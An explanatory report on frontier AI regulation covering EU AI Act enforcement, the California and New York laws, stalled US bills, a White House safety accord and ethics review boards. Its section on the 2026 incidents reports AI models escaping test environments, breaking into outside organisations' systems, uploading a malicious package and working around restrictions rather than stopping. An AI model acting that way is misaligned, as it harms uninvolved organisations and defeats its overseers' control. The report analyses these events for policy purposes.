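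| Who checks? | The company, and the AI Office if it chooses to | Mostly the company | Mostly the company, under a state office |
| Approval power? | None before release, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn | No | No |
| What follows a breach? | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
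| What does the public see? | Summaries, where the Code calls for them | The framework and reports on models, with redactions | The same as in California |

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the highest European fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The EU law requires less public disclosure, however. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when needed to reduce risks. European officials may therefore read full documents that are never made public.

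The states' definition of an incident is also narrow. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Both states use "catastrophic" only for harm such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. A developer could plausibly argue that it need not report such a break-in to either state if nobody was hurt.

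### Which promises came back

Several promises made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024 reappear in the laws, often in a different form.

| What companies had promised | In the EU | In California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers | A duty to test them, including with simulated attacks | A duty to publish summaries of risk assessments |
| Share information about risks with governments | Reports of serious incidents, and an unredacted framework | Reports of critical safety incidents |
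| Protect model weights | A duty to secure the model adequately | A duty to describe security measures and follow them |
| Publish reports on new models | A report to the AI Office before release | A public report before or at release |
| Help people recognise AI-made content | Machine-readable marks, under a separate part of the Act | Not in these two laws |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Risk tiers and criteria, under the Code | A duty to describe thresholds in the framework |
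| Not build or release a model whose risks stay above the threshold | More safeguards and a new assessment, under the Code | Binding only while the company's own framework contains it |

The change matters most for the security of model weights, where companies had scored worst when researchers looked for public evidence that they had kept the White House commitments. Under the AI Act, a company has to secure its models whether or not it tells the public how, and the Commission can ask for proof. The strongest promise made at Seoul was to stop if the risk was too great. The laws weakened this promise more than any other, and all three still let the company decide how much risk is too much.

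The Code does limit that freedom by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework, so the Commission can object if one company's framework falls well behind its rivals'. California's law has no such minimum. The Attorney General can penalise a company for ignoring its framework, but has much less basis for acting if the company writes an undemanding one and follows it.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

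The European duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, the Commission has given providers until August 2027 to comply.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if a company's documents are insufficient or if the Office suspects a systemic risk. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine under Article 101. By contrast, METR's staff had to accept Anthropic's refusals when they examined the company's research in the autumn.

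Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these "requests", but a company that ignores one can also be fined. If the company offers safeguards during talks, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. None of the other laws described here can make a particular voluntary promise enforceable so directly.

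Unlike an ethics board, the Commission has no power to approve a model before its release. It receives documents beforehand, but the company does not have to wait for an answer. A recall can do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

The AI Office has about 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. The Commission wants to hire 38 more people if the EU's 2027 budget allows. The office is small for a supervisor of some of the world's richest companies, though it is larger than the American office that oversees ethics boards. A report by the campaign group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

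Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Until then, Mätzler says, the office's approach had been very cooperative.

The break-ins soon became its first real test. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

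In November the Commission asked the companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

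### Whether the law covers testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that this exemption covers the break-ins because they happened during tests. In Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping. He also says the law's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

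An unnamed Commission official took the opposite view, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading of the exemption seems more straightforward. But Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and that duty would mean little if it never applied before release. According to Stanciuc, the Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. A court will probably have to settle the dispute.

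Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act also covers models that a company uses only in-house, because the exemption ends once a company deploys a model, internally or externally. On this view, a company could not describe a model as untested research while its engineers relied on it every day. However, the Act also exempts models used solely for scientific research, and a company whose models help to design new models might try to use that exemption.

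Unlike the rules for ethics boards, the AI Act mostly does not regulate research until it leads to a product. However, the incidents of 2026 showed that testing can also harm outsiders.

### Enforcement in the states

Nobody can enforce New York's law until January. Only the Attorney General can sue under California's law, so private groups have to use other laws. A nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. Incident reports in California are confidential, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year, which will give outsiders a first official picture of what companies report.

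### The stronger bills that failed

California's legislature had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, hire an independent auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For a first violation, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That maximum would have been at least $10 million for any covered model.

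Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that its requirements did not depend on whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill.

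Newsom then convened a group of experts, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. In an analysis, the California Assembly called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". Like SB 1047, SB 53 singles out the largest models, so that feature alone cannot have made the earlier bill unacceptable. The more important change was probably that SB 53 requires developers to explain what they do about dangerous models, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited their release.

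The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 also barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists an annual independent audit with a published report among the Act's duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act into line with California's SB 53, which does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk and lets companies decide how to use outside assessors.

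In both states, legislators voted for limits on release, but the governor insisted on disclosure instead. These decisions suggest that getting an executive to accept approval power was harder than finding the votes for it, though two governors are a small sample and each had a large technology or finance industry to consider.

### Attempts to override state laws

Supporters of a federal override, a national law that would displace state AI laws, say companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Universities had a similar worry in 1977 about a patchwork of gene-splicing laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

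President Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome and make some federal broadband money unavailable to states that had them, and White House advisers to draft a law overriding conflicting state rules. The broadband provision discourages regulation through a funding condition, the same tool the Public Health Service used in 1966 to require ethics review.

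An executive order cannot repeal a state law; that would take an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and the amendments followed three months later. New York also weakened the complaint about a patchwork of state laws by copying California's requirements, since one framework can now satisfy both states. Davis Polk notes that the New York office may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting incidents, so the Act leaves room for a national system.

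### A first step, or self-regulation with penalties

Those who see these laws as a first step can point out that later laws can build on each of them. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York has since used it as one. Regulators now have a right to information that companies once volunteered. They can use it to learn which rules would work, as researchers did with the pollution figures that American chemical plants had to report after Bhopal. The Commission can also use its powers more forcefully without new legislation. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years".

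In an open letter that Uuk describes, three European organisations and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about computing power and test results.

A law that enforces a company's own promises can also discourage it from making them. If a company can be penalized for breaking its framework but not for leaving a promise out, its lawyers will advise a vaguer framework. Within two months of SB 53 taking effect, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. It gave a different reason, and the timing may be a coincidence, but the law made the promise riskier to keep in writing. The new laws might also give companies grounds to treat their White House commitments as expired.

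This criticism applies more to the states than to the EU, where the Commission can judge a framework inadequate and test a model for itself. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to move in the same direction, but California would need a new law.

The AI Act has also survived while the EU cut back other rules. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, but left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models intact. As with the due diligence directive, the delayed rules had not yet taken effect. Using the Commission's powers will be harder than keeping them, because both companies it may now investigate are American. When the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, Soares reports, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would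 pay "a very big price".

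## The AI incidents of 2026 and Washington's response

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their AI models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. The incidents that led the European Commission to question two of these companies also alarmed members of the US Congress, but by early December Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI safety. The main federal response was a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House.

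### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI's July disclosure concerned the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July and had described four incidents by 9 September. Its account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes models practising break-ins on systems that Anthropic had told them were simulated. The test environment had a live internet connection by mistake. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real and carried on. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

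According to CNN, Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

The known victims were mostly businesses, and none of these accounts describes anyone physically hurt. In October Anthropic reported more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, one model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, but according to Fortune the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

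The companies disclosed most of these incidents themselves, whereas the public learned about Tuskegee from a leak. That is to the companies' credit, but outsiders still depended on what the companies noticed and when they chose to report it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

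In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly about existential risks from their companies' products. The break-ins gave legislators more concrete examples to cite. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to the country's computer systems, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

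### The June order

The Trump administration had begun changing its policy before the companies disclosed any of this. It had spent 2025 removing the previous administration's AI rules, mainly so that American companies could stay ahead of China. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the change partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software. After Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them.

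Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to endanger America's lead. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

The order concerns models with advanced cybersecurity abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified testing process. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and to work with officials to select those partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Press reports often described the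 provision instead as a month's review before public release.

The May draft allowed a preview of up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that some administration officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI". Unlike drug law, however, the June order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit, so a developer can decline the preview, or accept it and release the model regardless of what officials find.

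Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, approved of its voluntary character but thought the NSA's director had too much discretion. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of Claude, and Londoño feared the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it disliked. By contrast, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, told CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, that the government needed the power to block systems that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

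In August, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats asked the administration to explain how it was applying the order. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), a statement from Warner's office, criticized "haphazard responses" to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and opaque standards for judging their risk. A voluntary scheme with secret criteria can evidently leave companies unsure what the government wants, which is a common objection to regulation.

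### A draft with the power to block models

In September three senators were negotiating something much stronger. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms that Senate aides and others described to Reuters.

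The draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

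This would be approval power, but apparently weaker than an ethics board's, because under the draft as Reuters described it, a release would go ahead unless the government intervened. Officials could intervene only if they learned of a danger in time, so it mattered a great deal who tested the models and when.

That was also the main point of dispute. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have. The draft would also override state AI laws. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week. Within a day, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported concerns from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee.

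Congress also had little time to act. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, had signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after the November elections. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that the president still opposed regulation. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, and that his committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he added.

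### Warner's bill and the rest

Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had been pursuing legislation separately. In July he announced a bill that would require the government to test the most advanced models before release, with a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). He later proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would set up an AI Safety Board and provide for access to models 45 days before release.

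On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass this second bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised to continue. The Senate never voted on the bill, so it is unclear how many senators supported it.

The table shows the main proposals and where they stood when Congress left for the elections.

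| Proposal | What it would do | Position by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Create a duty of care and let the government block models | No agreement and no published text |
| Warner's July bill | Require government testing before release | Not passed |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill | Provide for access 45 days before release | Cruz blocked the attempt at quick passage |
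| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | The sponsors were asking for a vote |
| Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's House bill, the Frontier Act | Regulate AI broadly | The sponsors were promoting it |
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's House bill | Require a "kill switch" that a person can operate | The sponsors were promoting it |

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned another kill-switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found that senators expected none of the bills then in circulation to advance.

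Advocates of AI legislation can also find a bill too weak. In June, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. For such groups, a weak federal law could be worse than none because it might displace the binding rules that California and New York already have.

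None of these proposals had become law by early December, a month after the elections on 3 November. Any that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The White House accord

A few hours after news broke that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

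Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and releasing frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
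2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the company's teams and the auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord makes one important improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no arrangement for checking whether companies kept them. Its third and fourth layers at least provide for such checks. The reference to models entering outside systems also shows that the summer's incidents influenced the text.

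The accord says companies "should implement" the four layers, but it sets no penalty for failing to do so. Trump called it "morally binding", and it created no new regulatory requirement. The signatories wrote that they were "committed to doing this" whether or not any law required it. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) also quotes a remark that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord has no date or test for deciding when to do so. Germany's 2016 plan for human rights due diligence had both, and the German parliament legislated after companies missed the target.

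The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A weak control that works as designed could pass. The four layers do not include publication, so the auditor's findings go to the company's directors, but the Bangladesh Accord's inspectors had to publish their reports.

The Senate talks had stalled before anybody signed the accord, so the timing does not quite support the view that the accord was a way to forestall a law. As with gene splicing in the 1970s, legislation was in trouble for other reasons. Still, senators had known for weeks that the president opposed new rules, and opponents of a bill can cite the accord when the subject returns.

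### Deadlines in December and January

The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then announced dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
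| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor if it announces the appointment. They will find it harder to judge the "minimum internal standards", which can differ between companies. The White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

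The auditors have no deadline for finishing. METR's examination of a single subject, automated research at Anthropic, took eleven weeks. An auditor that starts work on 31 December is unlikely to have much to report a month later, so in their first reviews the boards may have to rely mostly on what the companies' own staff tell them.

### Pressure from existing law

AI companies can face legal trouble even without a new AI law. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News, the agency's inquiry into possible violations had begun that summer, and it reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI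 companies.

The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. This could matter for voluntary commitments, because a company that chooses to promise a safeguard publicly and then does not provide it may be unlawfully deceiving its customers. The law would do less to hold a company to a promise it had openly withdrawn, such as Anthropic's promise to pause. So far the FTC has only asked for information. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

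Private groups have gone further. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and public warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

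A judge may be reluctant to grant the nonprofits' request to halt an industry over harm that has not happened, under a law written for ordinary commercial misconduct. Even so, a lawsuit can make companies produce internal documents, and it does not depend on Congress or the president.

### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a draft law in Congress, and Politico published the draft on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

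The Senate draft would have let the government block a model and left the company to challenge the decision in court. Under Anthropic's version, the government would have to go to court first and prove that the danger was imminent. Such proof may be impossible for the risks that worry people most, since the evidence about a new model is often uncertain and much of it belongs to the developer. But officials could not easily use this power to punish a company for a political quarrel. Anthropic had reason to worry about that, because the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to limit military uses of Claude.

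The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this part was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Safety advocates had good reason to look closely, because a company that asks for regulation may prefer a rule it can easily meet to a stricter one that someone else writes.

### Should the companies police themselves?

The administration's main argument for self-policing is competition with China. In September, Trump wrote that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI and that talk of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX". He also found it strange that an industry's leaders would ask for regulation that he thought could bankrupt them. Speaker Johnson said, more mildly, that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. When Trump signed the June order, the White House said that overseeing all new models would have "chilling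 effects on free speech and innovation".

The worry about delay is reasonable if officials have to approve every model and have too few staff to do it. Ethics boards have delayed plenty of harmless research. Delay is a much weaker objection to requiring an external audit, which need not hold up a release and which the six companies have already agreed to. Several of the bills also covered only the most advanced models, so the White House's point about "all new models" does not apply to them.

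Critics reply that companies should not judge their own safety. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," Hawley and Blumenthal wrote. The summer's incidents partly support them. Anthropic's failure was in the testing itself, which self-policing relies on, and an outsider who checked the test environment might have noticed the internet connection. A government tester could make the same kind of mistake, so the better argument for outside checks is that a company suffers only part of the harm when its model breaks into somebody else's system, and it has commercial reasons to keep testing quickly.

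Even the accord's supporters disagree about how much it settles. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

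## Review boards proposed and tried for AI

The White House accord doesn't let outsiders stop an AI company from training or releasing a model. An ethics board can stop a drug trial, so one proposal is to make AI companies get a board's approval too. That would require a new law, because existing rules don't cover most private research. It would also require a different kind of board, because current boards are instructed to ignore much of what worries people about AI.

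### An experiment on Facebook users

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Scientific American's *Facebook Emotions Are Contagious* explains that researchers showed one group fewer positive posts and another group fewer negative posts. Software then analysed the language of the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly more positively.

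The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014 and caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that the users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outsider had properly reviewed the ethics of the study.

Some of the authors were from Cornell University, but its IRB had decided the project was outside its responsibility because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal's policy was that authors should follow the Common Rule, but in an expression of concern, which Retraction Watch reproduces, the editor accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to do so. If the same researchers had run the experiment with a federal grant, they would have needed a board's approval and would have had to ask for consent or persuade the board to waive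 that requirement. The harm was probably slight, but the duty to seek review depended on who ran the experiment, not on its effect on the users.

Nine months before the outcry, Calo (2013), in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, had proposed as a thought experiment that companies that study their customers have their own version of an IRB. Calo, a law professor, noted that critics of American privacy law commonly thought self-regulation had "left the fox in charge of the henhouse". An internal board would not change that unless a law required the company to obey it, and even then it would protect only the people the company was studying.

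### Risks that a board may not weigh

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether its new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. It recruits 100 volunteers, gives half of them access to the model, and compares how well the two groups do on related laboratory tasks. An IRB would ask whether the volunteers had given informed consent and whether the work could injure them, but not whether the model was too dangerous to release.

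The reason is the federal rule against weighing the long-range effects of a study's findings. Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024), in *Ethical AI governance*, warn that ignoring such effects may create an "ethical debt" as people develop technologies without enough thought for their long-term impact. The rule makes sense for research on topics such as welfare payments, where a board might otherwise block a study because its members disliked the policies the findings could support. In AI research, it excludes most of what a safety reviewer would want to discuss.

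Repealing that rule would not be enough, because the criteria concern risks to a study's subjects and the Common Rule covers only research about people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that boards like the one at their own university, Stanford, treat a study of an algorithm as outside the Common Rule. The rule on long-range effects would not have excluded the harm to the organisations that AI models broke into in 2026, because that harm was immediate. But a board would still have had no reason to consider those organisations, because they were not research subjects.

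Ethics committees in other countries do not all work under the same limits. Knight and colleagues studied the AI-related applications that one institution's committee received and concluded that existing committees can deal with the ethics of such research. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2024 workshop at the University of Oxford whose participants largely agreed, but wanted quicker decisions, periodic reviews and a panel of AI specialists whom committees could consult. Some feared that committees would be too strict with a project merely because it used AI.

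Both studies are about university research, such as developing a tool for diagnosing disease. They are fair evidence that an ethics committee can learn to review AI projects, but they provide little evidence on whether one could judge the risk of a catastrophe from a frontier model.

### Reviewing the risks to society

Bernstein and colleagues designed a board for the risks that IRBs leave out. Their Ethics and Society Review applied to researchers seeking grants from a large AI institute at Stanford. Applicants had to describe their project's risks to society, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world, and say what they would do about those risks. At least two academics read each proposal that the institute wanted to fund and scored their concern about it from 1 to 5. A panel from a range of fields, including medicine and philosophy, then discussed the most worrying proposals.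 The institute released no money until the review was complete, the same method the Public Health Service had used in 1966.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large proposals and on ten of the 35 small ones. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools might use them to replace teachers. The team promised to design the system on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could abuse. After some discussion, the team promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper it published about the sensors. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

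Of the 35 researchers leading the small projects, 23 answered a survey. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. IRBs are usually less well received, but the researchers who did not reply may have been less pleased, and a few participants had chosen the grant programme partly because of the review. Nobody measured whether the projects did less harm. The team's promise to write about privacy, for example, would not bind a company that later sold a stress sensor. The panel could also only recommend against a grant, and the institute made the final decision.

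NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried a check at the end of the research process, when authors submit papers. For its 2020 meeting, authors had to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of this statement, but they could flag ethical concerns. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that 13 technically strong papers went to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic data.

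So a conference can refuse researchers something they badly want without legal authority, but it does so after they have finished the work, and they can still publish a rejected paper elsewhere. Prunkl and colleagues also doubt that technical researchers can foresee social effects without help. They cite an earlier trial in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when applying for grants. None mentioned future effects on society, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth".

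Frontier AI companies do not need university grants or conference papers, so a similar check on them would have to control something they depend on, such as permission to sell their products.

### Boards inside companies

Some companies have set up boards of their own. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science, conducted between July and September 2023. Eight worked at organisations with an algorithm review board, the study's term for a committee that checks algorithms during development or before use. None of the 17 thought an IRB was enough for this job.

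Both boards in finance could refuse permission, as could three of the four in health care. The one board in technology and the one in government could only advise. At one financial company, low-risk approvals were almost instant and complex ones took between two weeks and a month. At one health organisation, the whole process could take more than a year.

Thirteen of the 17 named the conflict between responsible AI and profit as an obstacle. Hardly any could say how to tell whether a board was succeeding. Several organisations counted reviews or approvals, much as IRBs do, and one person suggested that not being sued might be a measure of success.

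Eight boards are too few to support claims about whole industries, and Hadley and colleagues looked for people who were likely to be involved in such work. Still, the difference between sectors is plausible. Banks and hospitals already answer to regulators when something goes wrong, so a manager who overrules the board takes a personal risk. Technology companies in 2023 usually had no such regulator.

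A company can also abolish a board that becomes awkward. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people with a purely advisory role on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. On 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had given any advice, saying that it could not work as intended.

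*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that ethics review of AI with military uses achieves little unless somebody has a veto. Its mathematical model assumes that a veto is always enforced, so it cannot show that one would work in practice.

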